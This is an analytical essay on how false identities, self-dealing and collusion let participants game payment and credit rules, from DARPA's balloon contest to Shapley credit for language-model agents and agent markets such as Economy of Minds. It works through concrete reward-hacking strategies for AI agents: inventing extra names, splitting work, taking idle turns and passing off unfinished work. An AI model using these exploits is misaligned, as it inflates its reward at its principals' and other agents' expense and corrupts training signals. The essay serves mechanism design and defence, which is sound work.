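The first unit of fake volume earns B/W and costs f, so self-dealing starts to pay when B/W is greater than f. As V grows, each further unit earns less, because the self-dealer already holds a larger share of the pool. Setting the gain from one more unit equal to its fee gives the most profitable amount,

V = √(BW/f) − W.

With a pool of $1,000, honest volume of $5,000 and a fee of 5%, the fake volume V is also $5,000, or half the market's total. The self-dealer takes $500 from the pool, pays $250 in fees and keeps $250, while the honest traders get $500 instead of $1,000.

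If many self-dealers compete, each keeps adding fake volume as long as it is profitable. The profit falls to zero only when total volume reaches B/f, which is $20,000 in this example. Of that, $15,000 is fake, so the operator would see four times the real volume.

But if the pool contains only fees that the market has collected, a self-dealer gets back at most the fees on the fake volume and so can't profit. The tea disclosure says the project will fund its post-launch reward pool by hand at first and expects to add recycled transaction fees later. If that pool were shared by volume, it would be open to self-dealing in the first stage and would become safe only if the outside money stopped.

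### Reputation and partners

Sellers can also trade with themselves to build a reputation. If buyers choose agents by the number of jobs they have completed, each fake job improves the seller's reputation by an amount worth R. The profit is then b + R − fp − c, which can be positive even when the operator pays no bonus. The developer who hoped that thousands of dependencies would lift a package in search results described this kind of incentive.

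The two agents don't need to have the same owner. Two strangers can agree to hire each other for worthless work and share the bonus, and they profit jointly under the same condition as a single owner would. An identity check won't stop this kind of passing, because the two accounts really do belong to different people. It does help against a single owner with hundreds of false identities.

The calculation assumes that the operator never catches anyone. Suppose that it detects a fake job with probability q, refuses the bonus and keeps the whole price, which already includes the fee. The expected profit falls to

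(1 − q)(b − fp) − c − qp.

With a fixed bonus of $1 and a one-in-two chance of detection, a fake ten-cent job still makes an expected profit of about 43 cents, because the owner has only ten cents to lose. Seizing the payment strongly deters large fake jobs but barely deters the small ones that a fixed bonus encourages.

### What is known about agents' own markets

There seems to be no reliable figure for how much paid work among AI agents is self-dealing. Payment counts and sales volumes don't reveal the share on x402, a standard that lets software pay for individual web requests, or on Virtuals, a platform where agents sell services to one another. This is because a public ledger shows which address paid which, but not whether both addresses belong to the same owner.

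RustChain, a blockchain project, reports 124 completed agent jobs. The count is self-reported, and even if it is exact, it doesn't show how many jobs came from independent buyers who wanted the work.

The study of tea suggests how an outside researcher might start to look for groups of connected accounts. Wyss and colleagues linked two accounts behind the likely spam whenever a package from one depended on a package from the other. In a job market, the links would be payments. A standard clustering algorithm then found 227 groups of accounts, which had published 88.3% of that spam. One group of 157 accounts had published 38,064 packages, and another of only four accounts had published 7,224.

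Clusters alone would be weaker evidence of self-dealing among AI agents, because an honest orchestrator that regularly hires the same few sub-agents would also form one, and a single company might legitimately own them all. A researcher would also have to check where a cluster's money comes from. An honest group earns money from customers who want the finished task, while a group that trades only with itself has no outside income except the bonus.

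## Extra names: fake intermediaries and false contributors

Some payment rules pay everyone who appears to have helped produce a result, so an owner can earn more by adding an extra name, even if no work is done under it. An owner who trades with a second account, by contrast, has to stage a job.

In 2009, the US defense research agency DARPA challenged teams to locate ten red weather balloons across the continental United States. A team from MIT won in 8 hours and 52 minutes, after signing up almost 4,400 people in about 36 hours. *Time Critical Social Mobilization* (Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues, 2010) describes the team's payment scheme. The team set aside $4,000 per balloon. The finder received $2,000, whoever had invited the finder received $1,000, the person who had invited the inviter received $500, and so on. Because each payment is half the one before, the total never reaches $4,000.

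This rule gives people a reason to recruit others, since they earn something if anyone they recruit finds a balloon. Recruits also have no reason to bypass the friend who invited them and sign up directly, because the finder earns $2,000 however long the chain of invitations is.

But suppose Ben invites Ana, and Ana finds a balloon. Ana should receive $2,000 and Ben $1,000. Instead, Ana invents a friend called Carl, invites him, and reports the balloon under his name. "Carl" now receives $2,000, Ana receives $1,000 as his inviter, and Ben's payment drops to $500. Ana collects $3,000. Half of her extra $1,000 comes from Ben, and the other half is money that the team would have kept. With m invented names, she collects

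$4,000 × (1 − 1/2^(m+1)),

which is $3,500 for two names and approaches $4,000 as she adds more.

Ben can cheat as well. If he invents someone between himself and Ana, he collects $1,000 and $500 instead of $1,000.

Pickard and colleagues knew about this weakness but found no successful case in their data. They suggest that the contest may have ended before people noticed the opportunity. A rule that stays in force for months wouldn't have that protection.

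### Why no rule for chains resists everything

Researchers call the general version of this problem a query incentive network. Someone with a question asks friends, who can answer it or pass it on to their own friends. When an answer arrives, the asker pays everyone on the chain that led to it.

Zhang and Tang (2023), in *Collusion-Proof and Sybil-Proof Reward Mechanisms for Query Incentive Networks*, ask whether any payment rule for such a chain can have three properties at once:

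- Everyone on the chain receives a positive payment.
- Nobody gains by appearing as several people. Such a rule is Sybil-proof.
- No group of neighbors on the chain gains by posing as one person. Such a rule is collusion-proof. An example of collusion is a solver who gives the answer to the inviter, who reports it as their own.

They prove that no rule has all three for chains of three or more people. The proof is short. Let x(i, n) be the payment to the person in position i on a chain of n people. If adding one false name never pays, then

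x(i, n) ≥ x(i, n+1) + x(i+1, n+1).

The same must hold for each of the two payments on the right, so

x(i, n) ≥ x(i, n+2) + 2x(i+1, n+2) + x(i+2, n+2).

And if three neighbors never gain by posing as one person, then

x(i, n) ≤ x(i, n+2) + x(i+1, n+2) + x(i+2, n+2).

The middle payment appears twice in one condition and once in the other, so both can hold only if it is zero or less. But the first property requires a positive payment to everyone on the chain. Paying in proportion to size avoids this conflict when a job is split in half, because each half is half as large and earns half as much. This doesn't work for a chain because a position on it has no size to divide.

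The table shows the total paid to all the names on a chain under three rules, each with a $4,000 budget. The "equal halving" rule is a simple illustration that pays each of the n people on a chain $4,000/2ⁿ. The last column uses a compromise that Zhang and Tang propose, with the parameter α set to 1/2.

| Names on the chain | MIT's rule | Equal halving | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,667 |
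| 2 | $3,000 | $2,000 | $3,111 |
| 3 | $3,500 | $1,500 | $2,741 |
| 4 | $3,750 | $1,000 | $2,160 |

A lone solver who invents extra names moves down the table, and a group that poses as one person moves up to the first row. Under MIT's rule, a solver always earns more by inventing names, but a group never gains by posing as one person. Under equal halving, inventing names never earns a solver more, but three people who would receive $1,500 together can collect $2,000 by posing as one.

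MIT's rule belongs to the first of two families that Zhang and Tang study. The solver receives an amount β, and each inviter receives a fixed fraction α of what the next person receives. The rule can be Sybil-proof or collusion-proof, depending on how β changes with the length of the chain, but never both. To be Sybil-proof, it has to pay the solver less when the chain is longer. If α is 1/2, the solver's payment has to fall by at least a third with each additional person, for example from $2,000 to $1,333 to $889.

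That creates a new problem for a contest like DARPA's, because recruits could then earn more by signing up directly than through the friend who told them about it. This can't happen in Zhang and Tang's model, where people can join only by invitation, but MIT's team had a public website where people could sign up directly.

The compromise rule pays the person in position i

α^(n−i) / (1 + α)^i

of the budget. One false name always pays under this rule, but no number of false names can more than double a person's payment. In the table, one false name raises the solver's payment by 17%, two raise it by 3%, and three lower it. Groups of two or three lose by posing as one person, and a group of four gains. Zhang and Tang argue that large groups are hard to assemble, because their members would have to strike deals up and down the chain. That is reasonable for people who barely know each other.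 AI agents that can message one another freely could probably arrange it much more easily.

The method of choosing the solver also discourages false names a little. If several people can answer, the job goes to the one with the shortest chain, so anyone who lengthens the chain with false names risks losing to a rival.

Babaioff, Dobzinski and colleagues (2011), in *On Bitcoin and Red Balloons*, accept a weaker guarantee. They ask only that false names don't pay when the other participants behave sensibly. In Bitcoin, computers compete to approve a transaction and collect its fee, so a computer that hears of a transaction has a reason to keep quiet about it. Babaioff and colleagues propose paying the computers that pass the news along, but only if the chain has no more than H names. If the winner is in position l and the basic prize is 1, each earlier name receives β and the winner receives

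1 + (H − l + 1)β.

If H is 5 and β is 0.2, a winner in position 3 receives 1.6. If the winner adds a false name and claims the prize from position 4, it receives 1.4 as the winner and 0.2 as its own inviter, for the same total of 1.6.

A computer that passes the news along can still double its payment from 0.2 to 0.4 by adding a false name, but this pushes the most distant computers it has reached over the limit of five. If every computer passes the news to three others, the first one has 120 computers below it within the limit, and a false name cuts that to 39. Whether the false name is worth adding depends on the competition. Suppose all the other computers pass the news along honestly and each is equally likely to win. With only one such tree of computers, a false name raises the first computer's expected reward from 0.21 to 0.44. With three competing trees, it lowers the expected reward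 from 0.072 to 0.062.

Babaioff and colleagues prove that honest behavior survives in their scheme if enough computers receive the information at the start. They also prove that, once chains can reach three levels, no scheme makes honest behavior the best choice regardless of what others do.

### A false contributor's share of the credit

A payer could also divide a fixed sum equally among everyone on the chain. A person working alone then gains nothing from extra names, but one of two people can raise their share from 1/2 to 2/3 by adding a third name. Extra names can also raise a person's share under the Shapley value, the standard method in game theory for dividing the value of a joint result.

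The Shapley value imagines the contributors joining a team one at a time. Each receives credit for how much the result improves when they join, averaged over every possible order. If there are N contributors and v(S) is what a group S can achieve without the others, the credit of contributor i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

summed over every group S that doesn't include i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. The credits always add up to the value of the full team's result, and a contributor who never changes the result gets nothing.

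Suppose that agents A and B are both essential to a result worth 1, and that credit is averaged over the orders in which they could join. Whoever joins second completes the result and gets all the credit for that order, so each agent averages 1/2. If A poses as k essential agents, there are k + 1 names, and each is equally likely to join last and complete the result. Each name gets 1/(k+1), so A collects k/(k+1). If A uses nine names, it gets 90% of the credit for half of the work.

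Inventing names isn't enough, though, because the effect depends on what they appear to do. The table shows A's combined share.

| What A's names do | 1 name | 2 names | 3 names | k names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each holds an essential part of A's work | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | k/(k+1) |
| One does A's work and the rest do nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Each can do all of A's work, and B is still essential | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/(k+1) |
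| Each can produce the whole result, and so can B | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | k/(k+1) |

In the third row, A loses credit by making itself replaceable. B completes the result in every order except those in which B joins first. A would therefore prefer the first row, which isn't hard to arrange because A could encrypt its file and leave the key with a second account, so that the principal needs both.

A different method of dividing credit wouldn't necessarily help. When k + 1 names are all essential, their contributions are indistinguishable, so any rule that pays out the full value and treats interchangeable names equally must give each one 1/(k+1) of that value.

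Extra names are less attractive when each one is charged, but they can still save their owner money. *Split Manipulations in Cost Sharing of Minimum Cost Spanning Tree* (Todo and Yokoo, 2020) studies people who share the cost of the cheapest network that connects them all to a source. The designer sees the accounts but not who owns them. In one example, two people need a network that costs 5. Under a popular rule, in which everyone pays for the link that joins them to the network, the first pays 4 and the second pays 1. If the first person adds a fake account at another location, the network's cost rises to 6, but the first person's two accounts together pay only 3, and the second person pays the other 3.

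A rule based on the Shapley value prevents people from lowering their bill by adding fake accounts. For example, two people each pay 2.5 at first. After one of them adds a fake account, each of the three accounts pays 2, so the cheater pays 4. Todo and Yokoo prove that splitting never saves the cheater money if three conditions hold: payments exactly cover costs, extra accounts never lower the total cost, and newcomers never raise anyone else's bill. The total can't fall and the others pay no more than before, so the cheater's accounts must cover any increase. But when A claims credit under k names instead of one, B's share falls from 1/2 to 1/(k+1).

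### Shapley credit for language-model agents

Since 2025, several research groups have used or proposed Shapley-style credit for training or paying language-model agents. Whether false contributors are a danger depends on who decides how many agents there are, which is often the orchestrator. In Zhang's survey of 84 works, 23 assign rewards or other training signals to individual agents, and only 8 assign them to the orchestrator.

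*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes SHARP, a system that lets an agent create others. A planner divides a question into sub-tasks, each of which starts a worker. The planner and workers are the same model with different instructions. Calculating exact Shapley values would take too much computation, so SHARP removes one worker's contribution at a time and checks whether the answer is still correct. The worker's credit is the result with its contribution minus the result without it.

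This shortcut is easier to inflate than the exact Shapley value. If two workers are both essential, removing either one ruins the answer, so each gets a credit of 1, for a total of 2. Splitting one essential job among k essential workers raises their combined credit from 1 to k, which has no upper limit.

SHARP largely avoids rewarding useless extra workers because it uses averages. The planner's credit depends on the mean of its workers' positive credits, not the sum, and the training objective also averages over agents. Four essential workers have a mean credit of 1, and adding four useless ones lowers it to 1/2. This defends against trivial sub-tasks better than Kimi K2.5's finish rate, which trivial sub-tasks raise. But a mean can still reward splitting. If one of two workers is essential and the other is useless, the mean is 1/2, and dividing the essential job among three workers raises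 it to 3/4.

The shortcut also gives no credit for double-checking. If two workers independently find the same answer, removing either one changes nothing, so both get zero.

SHARP averaged 32.56 on four benchmarks, compared with 30.81 for the best of the other trained multi-agent systems. The share of workers whose removal would have made a correct answer wrong rose from 11.03% to 12.96%, and the share that made the answer wrong fell from 5.48% to 4.40%. More than 80% of workers therefore made no difference on their own. Some of these were probably backups for each other, so the figure doesn't show that they were all unnecessary. The experiments also didn't test whether the planner had learned to split essential work.

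In *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, He, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained teams of agents to find contradictions in a collection of documents. Each team had four or eight copies of one small model, and the agents couldn't add members. The training method calculated each copy's Shapley share of the team's score, so copies that reported the same finding split the credit, and a wrong claim counted against the copy that made it. In teams of four, the share of claims that were correct rose from 33.3% before training to 58.4%. When the training rewarded each copy for its own success instead, the share fell to 12.2%, because a copy could gain from a doubtful claim while the whole team bore the penalty for its errors. Giving every copy the team's score also lowered the share, to 15.3%.

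If those copies could open more accounts, the last row of the table would apply. One of two agents that reported the same finding could collect 3/4 of the credit by reporting it under three names. The training method also multiplies each share by team size, which is harmless when the team is fixed but would otherwise increase the reward for adding each new name.

Hua, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-Coop*, use Shapley values to help self-interested agents negotiate payments. In one of their games, an agent pays 1 to pull a lever so that another can escape and earn 10. The total gain is 9, so each should end up with 4.5, and the agent that escapes should pay the other 5.5. The experiments assigned the agents their roles and didn't let them invent partners. If the lever took two hands to pull, and one agent could pose as two that each supplied a hand, it could claim two-thirds of the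 gain, or 6, leaving 3 for the agent that escapes.

Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose a training method, which they haven't tested, for a team with fixed roles, such as a planner, a database agent and an analyst. They list equal credit for equal agents among the properties of the Shapley value, so if either of two agents could have produced the result alone, one that copies the other gets half of the credit. Their claim that an agent earns almost no credit by duplicating another agent's work is therefore too optimistic.

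False names also increase the computation needed to assign credit. An exact Shapley value needs the result of every possible team, which means 256 teams for 8 names and more than a million for 20. He et al. can calculate these results by pooling the claims that each copy has already made. Other methods must rerun the system without some of its agents. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this as expensive and unstable for large language-based workflows.

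### Getting ahead in a queue

In a queue, an agent can use an extra name to finish sooner rather than to earn more money. Suppose A needs a shared server for 4 hours and B needs it for 3. If the server runs the shortest job first, B finishes after 3 hours and A after 7. But if A splits its job into two 2-hour jobs under different names, both run before B's, so A finishes after 4 hours and B after 7.

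Running the longest job first rewards merging instead. Suppose a third user, C, has a 2-hour job. A finishes after 4 hours, B after 7 and C after 9. If B and C submit their jobs as one 5-hour job, it runs first and both finish after 5 hours. Moulin showed in 2008 that every rule that orders jobs without randomness is open to splitting, merging or both.

His 2007 paper, *On Scheduling Fees to Prevent Merging, Splitting, and Transferring of Jobs*, keeps the shortest-first order and lets users pay each other. Payments can't prevent both splitting and merging, as noted earlier, but the paper singles out one system that prevents merging and another that prevents splitting. Preventing splitting has the greater drawback, because it conflicts with several simple tests of fairness.

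Moulin's lottery does better if users care only about their average wait. It fills the queue from last place to first, and each remaining job's chance of being drawn is proportional to its length. In the example, A's single 4-hour job has a 4/7 chance of going last. If A splits it, each 2-hour piece has a 2/7 chance, so the chance that A has the last job is still 4/7. The table shows each user's finishing time in hours, averaged for the lottery.

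| Order of jobs | A submits one job | A submits two jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest first | A: 7, B: 3 | A: 4, B: 7 |
| Moulin's lottery | A: 5.7, B: 4.7 | A: 5.7, B: 5.4 |

A gains nothing from splitting under the lottery. But splitting still hurts B, because one of A's pieces can run before B's job even when the other runs after it. The lottery therefore doesn't protect B from a user who splits out of carelessness or spite.

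The lottery is also somewhat slower than shortest-first. When the two users each submit one job, their finishing times add up to 10 hours under shortest-first and to an average of 10.4 hours under the lottery. Moulin proves that the lottery's total delay is at most twice the smallest possible total.

### What identity checks would have to establish

If the principal knew which names belonged to the same party, it could treat them as one. Ana would receive $2,000 for her balloon, and A would get half the credit no matter how many accounts it used. An identity check therefore has to determine who controls an account and who ends up with its money.

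Identifying the agent itself is much less useful, because an operator can run the same model under a thousand names or give each name a different model. Two accounts that run the same model may also have different owners. The teams studied by He and colleagues consist entirely of identical copies, and each copy can still find something that the others missed.

Pickard and colleagues suggest certified addresses, reputation ratings and criminal prosecution as protection against false names. For AI agents, these would have to apply to the operator, because an agent has no home address, can't go to prison, and can be replaced with a new copy if it gets a bad reputation. A good reputation is also weak evidence if the operator could have built it by hiring its own accounts. Tying ratings to a verified operator would help, as long as the operator can't easily register again as a new company.

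An imperfect check can still work if it makes each false name cost more than it earns. Under MIT's rule, Ana's first false name earns her $1,000, the second $500 and the third $250. If each name cost her $300 to verify, she would stop at two. But the real people she might invite would face the same cost, and few would pay $300 for a small chance of finding a balloon. A $5 fee would deter fewer recruits but leave eight false names profitable. Charging each operator once, rather than per agent, avoids much of this problem, but only if the check links all of an operator's agents to that operator.

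Ownership is easier to establish in training. In a system like SHARP, the principal runs every worker and can log which planner created it. Knowing who created the workers doesn't show whether the planner needed that many, so the principal still has to decide that.

Another approach is to count something that doesn't grow when an operator adds names. Babaioff and colleagues point out that Bitcoin relies on a majority of processing power rather than of declared identities, because identities are easy to fake. Moulin's lottery similarly counts hours of work. An operator who copies an agent gets another name immediately but still has to pay for the computing power to run it. This approach works when the principal wants computing power or hours of service. It wouldn't have helped MIT's team, which wanted to know who had told whom about the balloons.

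Even a perfect check on ownership wouldn't stop collusion or keep strangers from hiring each other for worthless work. If A gives a friend the key to its encrypted file, the two of them still collect two-thirds of the credit and B gets one-third.

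## Markets in which agents pay each other for control

A principal who can't tell which pieces a task needs can make agents pay for their turns. In a market for control, each agent buys the right to act from the agent that acted before it, and new money comes in only when the principal pays a reward. An agent that takes a needless turn has to buy that turn, and it recovers the price only if the next agent pays at least as much.

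Researchers have built such markets since the 1980s, mainly to work out which steps in a long sequence deserve credit for a reward at the end. Agents in the early versions could collect money without helping to solve the problem, so later designers added rules to stop this.

### From the bucket brigade to the Hayek machine

In *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber begin their history with the computer scientist John Holland's classifier systems. A classifier is a small rule with a condition and a message it can post when the condition holds. It also has a strength, which works like money. At each step, every rule whose condition matches a message on a shared list bids an amount based on its strength. The highest bidders post their messages and pay their bids to the rules that were active one step earlier. When a message leads to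 a useful action, an outside critic can raise the strength of the rules then active. Over many attempts, the reward passes back to the earlier rules that led to the action, like buckets along a line of people, which is why the method is called the bucket brigade.

This method did not keep the amount of money constant, so inflation was possible. The reward also had no clear owner, because many rules were active at once and usually shared it (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000, *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*). A rule could therefore profit just by being active at the right moment, even if its action did harm. Such systems rarely maintained stable chains of more than a few rules.

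In 1987, Schmidhuber proposed PSALM, a design in which the total credit changes only through consumption and outside reward. Kwee and his co-authors, who include Schmidhuber, call PSALMs the first systems to enforce this rule. But an agent could still take money from another and use it for a while without helping the system.

Baum's Hayek machine added property rights. It is named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices let people coordinate without a central planner. *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (Baum, 1996) describes a price mechanism that lets a new agent enter only if it is expected to be more useful than its direct competitors. According to *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999), the aim was to give each agent a reason to improve the performance of the whole system.

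In Baum and Durdanovic's version, the whole problem has one owner at a time. In each auction, every agent simulates its program on the current state and estimates the value of the result. It bids that estimate or all its wealth, whichever is less. The highest bidder pays the current owner, acts, and collects any outside reward plus the next winner's bid. All payments go to other agents, apart from a tiny tax on computation.

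New agents don't bring in new money either. A rich agent can create a mutated copy of itself, but it must supply the copy's starting wealth itself, and it takes about a tenth of the copy's profit in return. If agents accept only profitable trades, a newcomer can therefore earn money only by increasing what the system earns from outside.

The machine's main test was a puzzle in which it had to copy a stack of colored blocks. It earned a reward only if it announced that it had finished and the copy was correct. With a built-in function that counted correct blocks, and after a few hundred thousand practice puzzles, it solved nearly all puzzles with 100-block stacks, using hundreds of agents in sequence. The best run also solved almost 90% of puzzles with 200-block stacks. Without the counting function, the machine managed stacks of about 50 blocks.

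Baum and Durdanovic also tried breaking their own rules.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| New agents start with money from outside | Agents exploit the new money and stop cooperating on the puzzles |
| The tax takes out too much money | The population collapses to nearly random agents |
| A lottery weighted by bids picks each winner | The machine never solves stacks of more than six blocks |

Software bugs that created money had the same effect as outside funding for new agents. These results are direct evidence that agents in such a market find and use free money, even when nobody programmed them to look for it.

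Kwee and colleagues had trouble reproducing the machine's success. They rebuilt a later version and found that keeping it stable "seems to remain an art". Their system typically stopped improving at stacks of five blocks. When they supplied five agents that could already solve the puzzle, it reached 30 blocks within 1,000 attempts. Progress slowed sharply once they allowed new agents, probably because each newcomer bid slightly more than its rivals and so won the auction, however bad it was.

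### Economy of Minds

In *Economy of Minds* (June 2026), Qi, Su and colleagues applied the idea to language models. Their agents all run on the same frozen model and differ only in their instructions. Each agent has a wake-up condition, instructions for acting, a fixed bid and a balance. No orchestrator assigns the work. For mathematics problems, for example, the market starts with planners, executors and verifiers that can each write only a short passage per turn.

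A task proceeds as follows:

1. Each agent looks at the work so far and uses its wake-up condition to decide whether it is eligible to act.
2. The eligible agent with the highest bid wins the turn. Chance decides ties.
3. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The first winner pays "the house", which keeps the money.
4. The winner acts, and the next auction begins.
5. When the task ends, the last agent to act receives the outside reward.

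Agents periodically pay rent between tasks, and the system removes any that have gone bankrupt. It replaces them with altered copies of the richest agents, which Qi and colleagues call exploitation, and with corrected versions of failed agents, which they call exploration.

A new agent bids slightly more than the highest rival bid in the first auction it wakes up for, so it wins that auction and gets at least one trial. Its bid never changes afterward. Qi and colleagues also tried letting the language model choose bids and setting bids in proportion to wealth, but the fixed rule worked best. They note Baum's finding that adjustable bids can produce speculative bubbles.

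### Why an idle turn loses money

Suppose agent P1 makes a plan and bids 20, agent P2 carries it out and bids 60, and success pays 100. P1 pays 20 to the house and receives 60 from P2, for a profit of 40. P2 pays 60 and receives 100, also for a profit of 40.

Now an idle agent wakes up after P1, wins the turn with a bid of 61, and does nothing. It goes back to sleep, and P2 acts.

| Agent | Pays | Receives | Profit |
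|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 20 | 61 | 41 |
| Idle agent | 61 | 60 | −1 |
| P2 | 60 | 100 | 40 |

The agents together still earn 80. P2 is already bidding 60 when the idle agent needs the turn, so the idle agent has to bid more than 60 to win and then receives only P2's bid. If it does this on every task, the losses and the rent eventually bankrupt it.

In general, let bₜ be the bid of the agent that wins turn t and rₜ the outside reward for that turn. The agent's profit from the turn is

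rₜ + bₜ₊₁ − bₜ,

with no next bid after the last turn. Added up over n turns, the profits come to

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ − b₁.

After the first bid, the agents pay their bids to each other, so these bids cancel in the total, as the potentials did in the sum for the cleaning robot. Together, the agents gain only the outside reward minus the first bid. An owner with ten accounts in the chain only moves money between them, so false names don't create a profit here, although they do when a rule pays for each name.

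Qi and colleagues apply the same calculation to a coalition of agents within a larger market. Payments between members cancel, so the coalition can gain only from outside rewards and payments from other agents. They prove that if every possible surviving part of a coalition loses money on average, all its members eventually go bankrupt. They also warn that a coalition that doesn't lose money may survive and even form a monopoly.

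An unnecessary turn can break even if bids are equal. In an experiment by Kwee and colleagues, agents had to reach food in a small maze, with one bit of memory to help them. On one route, an agent set the memory to 1, the next moved north, and another set the memory back to 0 before three more moves reached the food. The move north required a memory of 1, so these agents needed the extra turns, but a more general rule for moving north would have made both memory changes unnecessary. Every bid had settled at 100, the value of the reward, so each agent on the route paid 100 and received 100. Only the small tax on computation made the longer route less profitable.

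### When outside money pays for turns

If the principal adds a reward of 5 for each turn, perhaps to encourage steady progress, the idle agent pays 61, receives 60 from P2 and 5 from the principal, and gains 4.

It can gain much more if it stays awake. Its bid of 61 beats P2's 60 again in the next auction, but this time the idle agent was also the previous actor, so it pays the 61 to itself. Each further turn costs it nothing and earns 5. After 20 turns in a row, it lets P2 finish and has made a profit of

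60 + (20 × 5) − 61 = 99.

The principal pays 210 for a result that would have cost 110 without the idle agent. If the idle agent never gives up control, the task fails, but the agent still makes a profit from its 13th turn on.

Baum and Durdanovic call the same move an ordinary property right. An owner can refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else, which costs her nothing because she pays herself. This was harmless in the block puzzles, where the machine earned nothing until it finished the copy.

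More competition doesn't solve the problem. A rival can outbid the idle agent and take its place, but P1 then receives the higher price and the principal still pays for the idle turns. Qi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, surviving bids approach the value of acting, which they define as the outside reward plus the next bid. That value therefore includes any reward for doing nothing. As with bonuses in a job market, the profit comes from outside money that exceeds the cost of a turn, and rent doesn't add to that cost because an agent pays the same rent however many turns it takes.

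The published training algorithm avoids this problem by paying a reward only at the end of a task, although the general payment rule allows one at every step. In the science experiments, agents with the same role can't act twice in a row. This stops an agent from paying itself, but two idle agents with different roles could still take turns if each turn earned a reward.

### Selling unfinished work to another agent

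Although internal payments can't enrich the whole group, one agent can gain at another's expense. Suppose agent Q outbids P1 with a bid of 21 and writes that the plan is ready when it isn't. This triggers P2, which pays Q 60 and fails. Q makes 39, and P2 loses 60.

If Q does this on every task, P2 soon goes bankrupt and Q loses its buyer. But if Q is active on only one task in five, and P2 always succeeds on the others, P2 receives an average of 80 and pays 60, so both agents stay solvent while a fifth of the tasks fail. P1 loses those turns but still profits on the rest. P2 would go bankrupt only if Q spoiled more than two-fifths of the tasks.

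This example follows from the fixed bids but isn't in the paper. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that each bid averages over all the tasks an agent wins. Agents in the Hayek machine simulate their next actions before bidding, so they can bid less when the work is unfinished. Economy of Minds relies on the wake-up condition to keep an agent away from such tasks, and that condition is the language model's judgment of what earlier agents have written.

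### Starting money for newcomers

New agents in Economy of Minds receive starting money, and the published algorithm doesn't take it from their parents. This resembles the outside funding that destroyed cooperation in the Hayek machine.

For example, suppose a newcomer starts with 100, outbids P2 with a bid of 61, and ruins the task. P1 paid 20 and receives 61, so it makes a profit of 41. That money comes from the newcomer's starting funds, since the principal has paid nothing. An agent that leads others into failure could therefore survive as long as newcomers keep arriving with money.

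The algorithm limits this subsidy by removing any agent that goes bankrupt during a task, restoring the other agents' balances to their pre-task levels, and running the task again. The newcomer has 39 left after its first failure. If it bids 61 and fails again, it goes bankrupt, and P1 has to return the second payment but keeps the first. The proof about coalitions doesn't cover the subsidy because it applies only to a fixed group that shrinks as members go bankrupt, and excludes new members who arrive with money.

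Qi and colleagues report no collapse like the one in the Hayek machine. Restoring the balances may be part of the reason, but their agents also had much less training in which to find a weakness. Economy of Minds trained on 100 mathematics problems, 40 science questions and 30 financial tasks, while the Hayek machine trained on hundreds of thousands of puzzles.

### Padded chains in the published runs

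The paper's appendices list the order in which agents acted in successful attempts at the science questions. Of the ten attempts listed, seven took three or four turns, one took five, and two took ten. Short attempts became more common later in training even though the population of agents had grown, whereas padding would have made them less common. But padded chains may be more common among failed attempts, which the list leaves out.

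In another experiment, CloudCast, agents tried to reduce the cost of transferring data between cloud services by editing the program that sends it. One attempt ended with six turns in a row by the finalizer role, whose job is to submit the program, and another ended with three. Only finalizers may bid near the end of an attempt, which probably explains some of the repetition. If a single agent took all six turns, five of them cost it nothing. Nobody has tested whether removing these turns would change the result, so it isn't clear how many were useful.

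Agents faced some pressure not to waste actions. Evaluators, the agents that request a test of the program, used up part of their testing budget early on without improving the score. Later versions were instructed to first run checks that used fewer resources. Qi and colleagues attribute such changes to the market. The limited testing budget may also have contributed, because an agent pays no more for a turn that wastes a test than for any other turn.

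### Paying for records and for inherited work

In a third experiment, agents looked for efficient ways to run neural-network calculations on a specialized chip. They earned money from outside only when they set a new record for the lowest energy multiplied by running time. Making a design worse and then restoring it earned nothing, because the old record still stood. This ruled out the cleaning robot's trick of dumping dirt and collecting it again.

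An agent that can improve a score from 100 to 50 could do so all at once or in steps, through 90, 80, 70 and 60. Whether it can earn more by splitting the improvement depends on how the payment varies with the improvement's size, which the paper doesn't specify.

| Payment for a new record | All at once | In five slices |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per record | 10 | 50 |
| 1 per point of improvement | 50 | 50 |
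| 1 per percent of improvement on the last record | 50 | about 65 |

As with fees for pieces of work, a fixed bonus rewards splitting, but payment in proportion to size (here, by points) does not. Paying by percentage also rewards splitting, because each percentage is taken of a smaller number than the last.

Slicing is risky in a market because a rival may find the whole improvement while the first agent is holding some of it back. Slicing can also happen unintentionally. If each record earned a fixed bonus, agents instructed to favor small, safe changes could earn more than agents instructed to favor large ones, so the system would copy the cautious agents more often. Qi and colleagues show that money flowed to agents that repeatedly contributed to records, but this would happen with or without slicing.

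CloudCast has a different weakness. According to the project page for *Economy of Minds*, the reward is the larger of zero and

1 − cost/1035,

where 1,035 is the approximate cost of the original program. Each attempt starts from the program that earlier attempts left behind, so an improvement earns the reward again every time. Attempt 27 reached a score of 0.365. Attempt 28 took nine turns and finished with the same score, so under this formula it earned the same reward without improving the result.

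Under this formula, agents earn less if they release an improvement in pieces. An improvement worth 0.3 earns 0.9 over three attempts if agents release all of it on the first, but only 0.6 if they release a third of it on each attempt. However, agents can also earn money by submitting inherited work unchanged, and the market then divides that money among agents that may have added nothing.

### How well the market worked

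Economy of Minds sometimes beat a single agent, though the best results look stronger than the averages.

| Test | Market, mean | Market, best | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH, Llama-3.1-8B) | 43.9% | 57.0% | 51.9%, single agent |
| Financial research | 52.5% | 65.0% | 45.0%, single agent |
| Scientific research | 8.5% | 20.0% | 1.8% mean and 5.0% best, self-improving agents |
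| CloudCast, cost | 673 | 657 | 930, evolutionary coding agent |

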